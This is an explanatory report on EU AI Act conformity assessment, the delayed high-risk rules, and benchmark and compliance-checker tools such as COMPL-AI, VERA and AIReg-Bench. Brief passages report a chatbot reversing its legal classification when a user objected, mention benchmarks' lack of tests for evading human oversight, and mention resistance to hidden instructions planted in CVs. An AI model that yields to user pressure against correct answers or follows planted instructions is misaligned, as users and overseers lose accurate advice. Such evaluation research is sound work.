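Biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions, have a different rule. The supplier may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards, or "common specifications", which are technical rules the Commission can adopt itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, it must use a notified body in any of these cases:

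- no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available;
- the supplier has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it;
- common specifications exist but the supplier has not applied them;
- the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, in which case the duty covers only the restricted part.

The supplier may choose any notified body, unless the system is intended for use by police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions. In those cases, a market surveillance authority, which is a public regulator, acts as the notified body.

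AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, is assessed under the product's own law, and the assessment also covers the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid using a notified body if they apply harmonised standards covering all the law's requirements. The amended Article 43 keeps this option only for manufacturers that have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. It also clarifies that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body.

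### What a notified body examines

Under *Annex VII* of the Act, a notified body assesses both the supplier's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. The supplier must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which makes it harder to apply to several bodies and keep the most favourable decision.

A notified body has much stronger powers than an auditor under California's new laws, who has no right of access:

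- **Data.** It gets full access to the training, validation and test data where this is relevant and necessary for its work, if appropriate through a remote connection.
- **Tests.** It may demand more evidence or further tests from the supplier. If the supplier's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
- **The model.** It can get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request, and after all other reasonable means of verifying conformity have proved insufficient.

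The last condition could matter a great deal for neural networks. An assessor who suspects that a face-recognition model relies on irrelevant details in the images might want to inspect its inner workings early, but would have to try everything else first.

If the system conforms, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states any conditions. A certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years, and the body can renew it after a reassessment. If the body refuses to issue a certificate, it must give detailed reasons. A supplier whose training data fail the requirements must retrain the system before applying again. The notified body also audits the supplier periodically and may retest certified systems during those audits.

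Software could do much of the testing and search the documentation for contradictions. But the Annex requires "adequate" tests and a reasoned decision, so someone has to judge whether the supplier tested the right things. For AI in regulated products, the 2026 amendments gave the notified body the power to assess and periodically audit the quality management system, in addition to its powers over data, tests and the model.

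### When a change requires a new assessment

A supplier must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the supplier did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that the supplier determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

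Suppose the supplier of the CV-ranking product documents a plan to retrain the model every month on new applications. It commits to releasing a new version only if that version orders at least 85% of pairs correctly and keeps the gap between the shortlisting rates of qualified men and women below three percentage points. Software can run both tests and block any version that fails. This is one of the better uses of automated assessment, because a person has already chosen the limits and the program only enforces them. But if the supplier extended the product from shortlisting applicants to choosing which employees to dismiss, it would need a new assessment even if both figures stayed the same.

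The supplier of a hiring tool decides for itself whether a change is substantial. If a notified body has issued a certificate, the supplier must report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides.

An employer can also take on the supplier's duties. If it uses a general chatbot to rank CVs, the Act treats it as the provider, because it has turned a product that was not high-risk into one that is. The chatbot's supplier must then hand over documentation, explain known failures and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers will presumably add such a clause, and an employer that ignores it would have to assess a product it knows little about.

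### General-purpose models and external evaluators

These procedures do not apply to general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Their developers have separate duties under the Act but do not need a declaration of conformity, a CE marking or a notified body. If the CV-ranking product uses such a model, the product's supplier must assess the product as a whole and agree in writing with the model's developer what information and access the supplier will get.

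The Act classes the most capable models as models "with systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests that try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must assess and reduce the risks. Article 55, which contains these duties, does not require anyone outside the company to do the evaluation. But developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models commit to using qualified, independent external evaluators. They are exempt from this commitment if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched early and found no suitable evaluator.

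The exception for failed searches makes it important to define a suitable evaluator. On 15 July 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to test for systemic risks and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office published its report on 21 October and said the report reflects its current view, which may change as the field develops.

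The proposal resembles the British plan to certify AI assessors before certifying their methods. It could prevent a developer from hiring a friendly evaluator, but the evaluator's report would still not certify the model, because the Act does not define a passing level of systemic risk. In September 2026, the TÜV-Verband called for independent bodies to test powerful models before release. The association represents Germany's technical inspection companies, which would be obvious candidates to do the testing.

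### Dates, standards and notified bodies in late 2026

The rules for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

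The standards had fallen behind well before then. They were due in August 2025, but Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, reported that CEN and CENELEC now expected to adopt them in 2026. In October 2025, the two organisations said in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that, to save time, they would skip the formal vote on any draft that received a positive result in its public enquiry and leave any comments for the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary. If the Commission agreed to cite such a standard, a supplier could gain the presumption of conformity from it even if reviewers had already pointed out faults in it.

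EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the first standard written for the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records its adoption on 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. In July, Luxembourg's list of standards (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026) still showed the standards on risk management, datasets, bias, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as under development, along with a framework for conformity assessment.

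Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 covers the supplier's organisation, not the product. It does not let biometric suppliers avoid a notified body, because that option depends on standards for Articles 8 to 15, whereas EN 18286 supports Article 17. Unless other standards or common specifications are available in time, every supplier of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body in December 2027.

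It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the Act. Designations appear in NANDO, the Commission's public database, but the national authorities that make them started late. In July 2026, when Germany's upper house cleared the country's implementing law, the TÜV-Verband was still calling for the designation process to be set up quickly (*KI-MIG*, 2026).

The Omnibus tries to speed this up. An organisation that already assesses products such as medical devices can seek an AI designation through a single application and a unified procedure, where the product's own law provides for one. In the meantime, it may assess AI in those products if its national authority has checked its independence and competence, but it must apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028. Designations will also be limited by codes, which separate remote identification from emotion recognition,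 for example, and systems that process text from those that process images. A notified body will need the right codes for each system it assesses.

The AI Office now supervises most systems whose supplier also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and it is responsible for any third-party conformity assessments those systems need. The Commission must delegate these assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, although the supplier still pays them directly.

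### The argument over the delay

The official case for the delay is that suppliers could not reasonably comply in time. According to a recital in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, standards and national systems for conformity assessment were both late, which made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". This argument is most convincing for biometric systems, because a supplier that must use a notified body cannot lawfully sell its product if none exist. The supplier of a hiring tool could have carried out its own assessment without standards, though it would have had to guess how authorities would interpret words such as "appropriate".

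The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes the Commission's first proposal, under which the rules would have started once standards and other support were available, or on the present dates at the latest. The legislature kept the dates and dropped the condition. This was an improvement, because the condition would have given the committees that write standards some control over when the rules started, and the companies the law regulates have experts on those committees.

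Much of the burden of the delay falls on job applicants, who must wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection against badly designed hiring tools, although EU law on discrimination and data protection still applies to them. Many will wait even longer, because the rules do not cover a system already on the market before the new date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A supplier could start selling the CV-ranking product in November 2027 and continue for years without an assessment, as long as it did not change the design significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

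The delay has not settled the dispute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that civil-society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. The same month, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters because the standards have legal effect. If a committee sets a weak threshold for bias in a standard and the Commission cites that standard, a rejected applicant may find that the authorities presume the product lawful.

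### The argument over self-assessment

The 2024 Act relied on suppliers to assess their own systems and limited the role of professional certifiers, at least at first. The reason given was that certifiers had experience with product safety but less with the risks of stand-alone AI. A supplier also knows its own system better than an outside assessor could, and compulsory outside assessment would cost small companies proportionally more. After a product goes on sale, authorities can still demand documentation and data. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, they can fine a supplier up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small and medium-sized companies).

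But the supplier answers every question in the right-hand column of the table above, and has a financial interest in answers that let it sell the product. An authority will usually look only if something draws its attention, and rejected applicants seldom know enough to complain. The TÜV-Verband, whose members sell independent assessments, also objects to relaxing third-party checks elsewhere. In December 2026, it warned that fewer independent checks of medical devices, together with exemptions from the AI Act, could create new risks for patients. The group's commercial interest does not make the warning wrong, although notified bodies have a mixed record with medical devices.

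Automation strengthens the case for self-assessment where the duty is measurable. If the supplier keeps the test set, the code and the model version, an authority can rerun the accuracy test years later and compare the results. This does not work for judgments, such as the supplier's decision that a certain risk was acceptable, and the authority has little to check if the supplier recorded only its conclusion. For duties that depend on such judgments, an outside assessor who does not profit from the sale can give a second opinion that better software would not provide.

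Article 43 already empowers the Commission to extend the notified-body procedure, or parts of it, to hiring tools and the other systems that suppliers now assess themselves, so the EU would not need to pass another law. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The effect of internal control will be hard to judge until the rules have applied for some time, and adding hiring tools would increase demand for notified bodies, which member states have been slow to designate.

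## COMPL-AI: turning legal requirements into benchmark scores

Most of the standards for the AI Act are unfinished, but researchers have already tried to turn its general terms into tests. In October 2024, ETH Zurich, the Sofia research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI, which INSAIT (2024) announced as the first framework for evaluating generative AI under the Act. It consists of their own interpretation of the law as a list of technical requirements, and free software that tests a language model against them. The software runs the model through public benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers) and returns scores between 0 and 1.

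### From six principles to eighteen requirements

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) starts from six ethical principles in a recital of the Act. They cover human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy and data handling, transparency, fairness between groups, and effects on society and the environment.

The researchers collected the Act's duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, translated them into properties already studied in machine learning, and grouped the properties by principle. This gave them eighteen technical requirements, and they found public benchmarks for twelve.

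COMPL-AI leaves out one principle, human oversight. The researchers could test only models, not the products that contain them, and they decided that human oversight imposes no technical requirement on a model. A COMPL-AI score therefore does not show whether recruiters can overrule a CV ranking.

### One requirement, from the law to the score

Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and Article 14 requires that the people overseeing these systems can interpret it correctly. For example, a recruiter who sees that an applicant scored 82 should know what that score means.

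Guldimann and colleagues call this requirement "interpretability". Researchers cannot yet trace how a large language model arrives at its answers in realistic uses, so COMPL-AI measures the model's calibration instead. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The software groups the answers by confidence and finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, with larger groups given more weight. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the calibration error is 10 points.

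COMPL-AI measures interpretability with two tests. In one, the model answers trivia questions and then judges whether its answers were correct. In the other, it picks film titles that match a row of emoji, and the software compares the probabilities the model gave the titles with the right answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 and 0.954, which average to 0.98.

GPT-4 Turbo's transparency score is 0.71, the average of that figure, 0.89 for general capabilities, 0.97 for disclosing that it is an AI, and zero for traceability. Traceability requires a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets software recognise machine-written text, and no model in the study offered one. GPT-4 Turbo's overall score is 0.84 when averaged across the five principles that have scores, or 0.81 when averaged directly across the individual requirements.

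The legal requirement concerns what a recruiter understands, but the tests measure how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy on questions about trivia and films. Good calibration would help the recruiter only if it carried over to CVs and the product displayed the model's confidence. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that calibration covers only part of interpretability.

### The results of 2024

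The researchers tested twelve models, all of which have since been superseded. GPT-4 Turbo came first with 0.84 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus second with 0.82, while the smallest Llama 2 model and Mistral-7B shared last place with 0.72. Every model scored at least 0.96 for avoiding harmful and toxic content. Fairness scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.63, and scores for resisting cyberattacks ranged from 0.27 to 0.80.

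Small differences between models could come from missing tests. GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus on transparency by 0.71 to 0.64, but the researchers had no interpretability score for Claude and left that requirement out of its average. On the three transparency requirements that both models had scores for, Claude led by 0.64 to 0.62.

Guldimann and colleagues concluded that none of the twelve models fully complied with the Act, mainly because the developers had published too little about their training and data, not because the models scored poorly. They also state that COMPL-AI is "not an official auditing software" and that nobody should read its results as legally binding. They cannot say whether 0.84, or any other score, amounts to compliance until standards set thresholds.

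INSAIT later reported that the suite had found regulatory flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The same models did well at avoiding toxic text, better than the Llama and Qwen models DeepSeek had built them on.

### Requirements without a usable benchmark

Six of the eighteen requirements have no benchmark score, for three different reasons.

- **No adequate measure exists.** This applies to explainability and to corrigibility, which here means how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. A language model can write an explanation of its answer, but the explanation is often unreliable. Corrigibility has no agreed technical definition and depends heavily on the rest of the product.
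- **The supplier has to provide the information.** COMPL-AI has forms for the general description of the model and for its environmental impact. The software calculates energy use and carbon emissions from the hardware and training time that the supplier enters.
- **The requirement is itself a summary.** The summary of risks and the summary of evaluations repeat results from other tests.

The benchmarks for some of the other twelve requirements did not work in practice. The researchers could not test the suitability of training data because they had no access to it. They tested for copyright infringement by giving models the beginnings of passages from copyrighted books and checking whether the models reproduced the rest. They tested privacy by giving models people's names and checking whether the models completed those people's email addresses. Without the training data, the researchers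 had to guess which books and people to try. Nearly every model got a perfect or almost perfect score, and the researchers call the two benchmarks "largely ineffective". The scores still count towards the average. Without the privacy and data principle, GPT-4 Turbo's overall score would have been 0.80 instead of 0.84.

The current version of the suite has no tasks for training data, copyright, privacy or traceability. According to the project's software page, *COMPL-AI* (ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI), the developers are rebuilding the suite on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. The page lists 27 tasks under nine headings. Nine of the tasks measure general capabilities, including difficult mathematics and programming tests that the 2024 version did not have. A new heading, "societal alignment", contains tests of truthfulness and honesty. The developers plan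 to add support for the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

### What an average can hide

Suppose two suppliers of CV-ranking products obtain these scores:

| Requirement | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Robustness | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Disclosure that AI is in use | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Absence of discrimination | 0.20 | 0.76 |
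| **Average** | **0.80** | **0.78** |

Product A has the better average but fails badly on discrimination. A rule requiring at least 0.70 on every line would reject A and accept B. The law is more like this rule, because a supplier cannot make up for discrimination with good cybersecurity.

Guldimann and colleagues use simple averages because the Act does not rank its requirements. This is a good reason to weight the requirements equally, but not to let a high score on one cancel a low score on another. They guard against this in one of their fairness tests by taking the worst result within each characteristic, such as religion, before averaging across characteristics.

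Averaging also makes sense only if a score means roughly the same thing on every test. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.50 for fairness is the average of 0.88 and 0.13, from two tests with little in common. In the first, the model guessed from personal data whether people earned more than a certain amount, and the software compared the results for men and women. A model that put everybody in the same income bracket would have scored a perfect 1.00. In the second, the model recommended 20 films by a given director, then did so again after learning, say, the user's religion or age. The score is the number of films on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists with ten films in common score 10/30, or 0.33. This shows how much the list changed but not whether the change harmed the user. It is hard to say what the average of these two results means, and which measure of fairness the law requires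 is a further question.

Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that an engineer who receives only a single compliance score, such as COMPL-AI's, does not know what to repair. They want automated checks to identify, for instance, the faulty dataset and the provision it violates.

### Construct validity

COMPL-AI's benchmarks may not measure the properties they are named for, and its scores inherit any such weakness in construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviews this problem in language-model benchmarks. The reviewers started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in six major machine-learning and language-processing venues. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and further screening, partly with a language model, left 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark,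 and recorded what each claimed to measure and how.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, reports the main findings. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest have no good way to tell whether the differences were due to chance. In 27%, the benchmark's creators relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever material was easy to get. Many articles used contested or unclear definitions of the property being measured. The sample consists of research articles, so the percentages do not directly describe the benchmarks in COMPL-AI or those that companies use in-house.

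*EvalSafetyGap* divides validity into several kinds, and a test of a CV-ranking model could fail on any of them:

- **Content validity.** The test covers the relevant ground, such as nursing jobs as well as engineering jobs.
- **Convergent and discriminant validity.** The scores agree with other measures of the same property and differ from measures of other properties. A "fairness" score that only rose and fell with general ability would fail here.
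- **Predictive and ecological validity.** The scores support claims about later results and real use, for instance that applicants with high rankings do well in the job.

Repeating the test does not reveal such faults, because a fairness test that leaves out disabled applicants can give the same score every time.

### Which risks the benchmarks cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, August 2025) examined content validity on a large scale. The EU's code of practice lists characteristics of general-purpose models that could contribute to systemic risks. Thirteen are capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and nine are propensities, or tendencies in behaviour, such as hallucination (presenting false information as fact). The researchers set out to count how many questions in popular benchmarks test for each characteristic.

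They read the public documentation of five large AI developers and chose five benchmarks that appeared in it. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer collection of expert-written questions. Together the six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, 59% of them from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with every capability or propensity each question tested. Three language models then labelled the same sample. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, so it labelled the whole collection. The table shows part of the result, in which a question could have more than one label.

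| Characteristic in the code of practice | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
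| Automated AI research | 0 |

A developer could thus publish scores on all six benchmarks after testing almost nothing relevant to losing control of a model. Even the topics with many questions are tested less thoroughly than a reader might assume from the counts. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, and any wrong answer to them counts as a hallucination, even though the model may not know the subject. About 96% of the bias questions come from a single benchmark, BBQ.

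The labels need some caution. Gemini agreed well with the experts, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But a random sample of 597 would probably include none of the 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, so the comparison with the experts is little evidence of how well Gemini recognised them. If Gemini found only one such question in ten, the true number would be 170, still less than 0.1% of the collection. The shortage is therefore real, even if some of the zeros are wrong.

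Other labels look doubtful. Gemini marked 1,852 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number as tests of hallucination. The exam consists mostly of hard academic questions, so Gemini may have attached the same set of labels to nearly all of them. Prandi and colleagues point out that most of the 9,502 questions Gemini labelled as testing the use of images or sound are text questions that only mention something visual, such as a diagram.

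The choice of benchmarks also affected the result. The six do not include SecureBio's tests, which the researchers found in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation, or the confidential evaluations that developers commission from outside organisations. The study supports a narrower conclusion, which Prandi and colleagues also draw, that public benchmarks alone are not enough to show that a developer has assessed the risks in the code.

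### The choices inside an accuracy figure

Software can check accuracy only after people have decided what it should measure. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) identify four partly ethical choices behind every accuracy result: which measures to use, how to balance them, which data to test on, and what level to accept.

The main example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One app claimed "99.8% accuracy", but melanoma is so rare that an app could reach that figure without finding any cancers. If 20 of 10,000 users have melanoma, an app that tells everyone they are healthy is correct for 9,980 of them. An app that finds 18 of the 20 cancers but wrongly alarms 500 healthy people is correct for only about 95% of users, yet most doctors would surely prefer it.

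Preferring the second app means deciding that finding 18 more cancers is worth 500 false alarms. A developer can express this judgment by counting a missed cancer as U times as bad as a false alarm. The first app's errors then add up to 20U and the second's to 2U + 500, so the second is better if U is greater than about 28. No test can determine U. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that using such a number assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial.

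Developers often combine several measures into one. For a cancer detector, the F-score combines the share of cancers found with the share of alarms that were correct. A single figure is convenient, but it makes it hard for an outsider to tell which errors the developer considered worse. Separate figures are easier to interpret, although somebody still has to set a minimum for each.

The test data can also hide errors. A developer may match the population's proportions of women and of Black people and still include hardly any Black women. The overall accuracy could then be correct but provide almost no evidence of how well the app works for them.

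The same choices arise in hiring. If a CV-ranking model must order 85% of pairs correctly, all mistakes count equally. Swapping two applicants who had no chance counts as much as dropping the best applicant below the cut-off.

A European standard on accuracy and robustness is in preparation, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to prescribe mainly procedures and leave these choices to suppliers. The Act does require suppliers to justify their measures and to report accuracy for the groups they intend the system to be used on. An assessor can therefore at least examine the supplier's reasons, which can't be learned from a percentage alone.

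### Measuring a model and interpreting the measurement

In a large company, the engineers who run the tests are often not the people who approve the product. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, describe the trouble this caused at the bank BNP Paribas. In one review, someone asked why a model had scored 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI, and staff had to search a 209-line log for the ten responses that produced the score. VERA, published in October 2026, is a dashboard that runs public benchmarks, arranges the results by COMPL-AI's requirements and lets a reviewer open each score to see the tests and answers behind it.

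The team asked ten employees factual questions about a finished evaluation, first with the raw files and then with the dashboard. They got 27 of 60 answers right from the files and 42 of 60 with the dashboard. The largest gain was on a question about how many requirements fell into each colour band, which one person answered correctly from the files and nine with the dashboard. Scores fell on one question, where seven people could count the benchmarks in the log but only three could on the dashboard, which groups them by requirement. Everyone used the files first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Nine of the ten were AI researchers, so the study does not show whether the dashboard helps the compliance staff the team built it for.

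VERA also shows how much a headline figure can depend on decisions about presentation. Its "Trust Factor" combines four requirements, weighted 35% for resistance to cyberattacks, 25% for avoiding toxic content, and 20% each for privacy and robustness. A score of 70 or more out of 100 is green. In a trial with four small models, Mistral 7B came first with 67.0 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.4, so both were orange. Swapping the weights for cyberattacks and toxic content would have raised Llama's score to 70.2, making it green and putting it ahead of Mistral, without any change in the models' answers.

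More than half of Llama's 66.4 points came from results that did not distinguish between the models. The privacy score came from a scan of 230 invented banking documents, so it was the same for every model. The robustness score came from a simpler substitute for the proper test, and all four models got 1.000. The team now labels such substitutes, after someone in an earlier review at the bank mistook one for a real measurement. Quériaux and colleagues describe the weights and colour bands as policy choices and the Trust Factor as an aid to navigation rather than a verdict, but a manager who sees a green dial may not make that distinction.

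### The case for rough measures

COMPL-AI can be useful even if its scores do not prove compliance, because anybody with access to the model can repeat the public test and dispute the result. Without such a test, an employer has little evidence to challenge a supplier's claim that the model in its CV-ranking product is robust and fair.

An employer can often learn more from a low score than from a high one. When Guldimann and colleagues asked models 74 questions testing whether they would claim to be human, Yi-34B answered correctly only 36% of the time. Few suppliers would advertise that result. It shows the supplier that the product needs a notice telling users they are dealing with an AI. It does not prove a breach of the law, because the duty to inform people applies to the whole system, and an on-screen notice might satisfy it.

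Rough measures are also useful for detecting when a product has become worse. If the supplier of the CV-ranking product switches to a newer language model and the product's score for resisting hidden instructions in CVs falls from 0.80 to 0.55, the supplier can see that something has gone wrong without knowing what score the law requires. Many faults in the test matter less in this comparison because they affect both versions.

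Marino and Lane think such checks will have to become automatic and continuous. Modern AI systems change so often that a system may already be different by the time human assessors finish. They also consider a false finding of compliance especially harmful, because it stops anyone from making the necessary repairs.

To compare an updated model with the old one, the supplier should run both on the same version of the test suite. COMPL-AI's developers warn against comparing scores from the old and new versions of their suite, even on the same benchmark. They have to update the tests because models become too capable for them and the questions may leak into training data. The tests must also be able to detect faults that an update introduces. A test that gives every model 1.00 for privacy will probably give 1.00 to an update that leaks applicants' addresses.

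## Software that checks questionnaires and documents for compliance

Unlike COMPL-AI, some compliance software never runs the model. It processes the supplier's answers to a questionnaire, or documents the supplier wrote, and returns a legal conclusion, for example that a product is high-risk or that its human oversight probably breaches Article 14. This software can cover duties that no benchmark measures, but it relies almost entirely on information from the supplier.

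### Questionnaires, chatbots and document analysers

In a branching questionnaire, each answer determines the next question. The supplier of the CV-ranking product might select "employment", then "evaluating candidates", and learn that the product is high-risk. This format suits the AI Act, which has many conditions and exceptions. A fixed questionnaire has the same questions for every supplier, often with only yes or no answers. It is quicker to complete but doesn't allow follow-up questions about an unusual answer. The result of either kind is based only on the supplier's answers.

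With a chatbot, the supplier can describe the product in its own words and ask what a legal term means. The chatbot can consider details that a questionnaire's designer didn't anticipate, but only if the supplier mentions them. Its answer may also depend on the supplier's phrasing.

Document analysers compare the supplier's documentation with a list of legal requirements and look for gaps. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes one that checks a model card (a structured description of a model, its data and its intended use) against five laws, including the AI Act. The check takes under two minutes and costs about $3, whereas one commercial platform for managing AI compliance costs $170,000 a year. Twelve practitioners who tried PASTA needed 28 minutes on average to fill in the card. Its violation scores had a correlation of 0.63 with those of legal experts, where 1 would mean that both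 ranked the cases in the same order.

An analyser like this uses much more information than a questionnaire provides, but it still cannot examine the product itself. Some commercial platforms also scan code or system records, which they can do only once the system is built.

### Twelve checkers and six test cases

In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined how well such tools work. They found 45 through Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and OpenAI's store of custom chatbots, and selected 12 that were open to the public, performed an assessment, had a reasonable number of users and relied on the final text of the Act. Six were branching questionnaires, two were fixed questionnaires, two were chatbots and two were technical tools (a document analyser and COMPL-AI). The European Commission provides one of the questionnaires. Another,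 from a non-profit organisation, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

The researchers first recorded which articles each tool covered. Ten of the 12 covered Articles 5 and 6, which determine whether a system is prohibited or high-risk. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for high-risk systems, and none of the six branching questionnaires covered any of them. The supplier of the CV-ranking product would learn from such a questionnaire that it has duties, but not whether its data or human oversight would satisfy them. The count of four or five may be too high, because it includes both chatbots, which will discuss almost any article if the user brings it up.

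A few questions can often establish that a product ranks job applicants, but judging its data governance requires evidence about datasets and working practices. Many of these tools are advertised only as a way to classify a system.

The researchers then invented six cases:

- an employer that uses emotion recognition at work, which the Act prohibits;
- a supplier of CV-screening software;
- an online shop with a chatbot;
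- a company that sells access to a general-purpose model;
- a user of a spam filter;
- a developer of a model used only for research.

They entered each case into the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. The reports' average length ranged from 46 words for one tool to 1,023 for another. Every tool gave a risk level and some obligations, but only four established whether the user was the provider or, for example, an employer using somebody else's product. These roles have different obligations, so a report that doesn't distinguish between them may give a provider the wrong list.

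On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge, such as "may" or "likely". The rate was 49% for the CV-screening case. In the collections of scientific writing used for comparison, the rate was between 13% and 23%.

They also looked at sentences containing words such as "must", "should" and "need". In the average report that had any, 84% of these sentences gave no instruction the user could carry out. For instance, "You need to follow these transparency obligations" names a duty without explaining how to fulfil it. If such statements of duty count as useful advice, the figure falls to 33%.

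One of the chatbots, a custom version of ChatGPT, wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The objection helped in this case, but a supplier could also keep objecting to a correct answer until the chatbot changes it. The chatbot's answer also depended on the underlying model. Given the same prompt, it wrongly classified the system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5.

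Questionnaires are more consistent, but they can repeat the same error every time. The TÜV Risk Navigator classified any system with "real-time biometric identification" as prohibited, although the ban concerns police use in public places. A private company with such a system had to answer that it did not perform this kind of identification in order to continue. Tao and colleagues did not see any of the 12 tools check whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before reaching a conclusion.

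The study gives no error rate because the researchers did not establish the correct legal answer for every report. They counted hedges with a list of 213 cues, which cannot distinguish vagueness from appropriate caution. Two people did the coding and settled disagreements by discussion, but the study does not report how often they disagreed. The researchers collected the tools in September 2025, so newer ones are missing.

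### Newer assistants

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested more recent chatbots with 110 questions about the Act. It compared five assistants built for regulatory work with three general-purpose ones, two of which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With a simple search of the Act's text, GPT-5.5 answered 89% of the questions fully correctly. The best specialist assistant reached 90% and the worst 63%. Even the worst scored 97% for professional tone, so a user could not have identified it as the worst from its tone.

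In a harder version, each question came after a long conversation, and the user then told the assistant that its answer might contain hallucinations. GPT-5.5 still scored 89% when it searched the Act, but fell from 89% to 85% when it searched the web instead. Some weaker assistants improved, apparently because the challenge prompted them to correct poor first answers. Giving in to users seems to be a smaller problem than the earlier example suggests, at least when the user only expresses doubt. A supplier arguing for a particular classification would be a harder test.

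The question that assistants failed most often also complicates the criticism of hedging. It asked whether a system that structures information or removes duplicates for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk. The benchmark required a clear "no", but the assistants tended to answer "not necessarily". Virgolin and colleagues accept that this requirement may partly reflect the annotator's preference. "Not necessarily" looks like the better answer for hiring software, because a system that profiles applicants is high-risk even if its task is narrow. A good checker would say which fact the answer depends on and ask the user for it.

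### AIReg-Bench: language models against legal experts

Answering questions about a law is easier than deciding whether a particular system complies with it. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *AIReg-Bench*, tested the harder task. Companies rarely publish their technical documentation, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write 120 excerpts in three steps:

1. The model invented AI systems for eight high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring.
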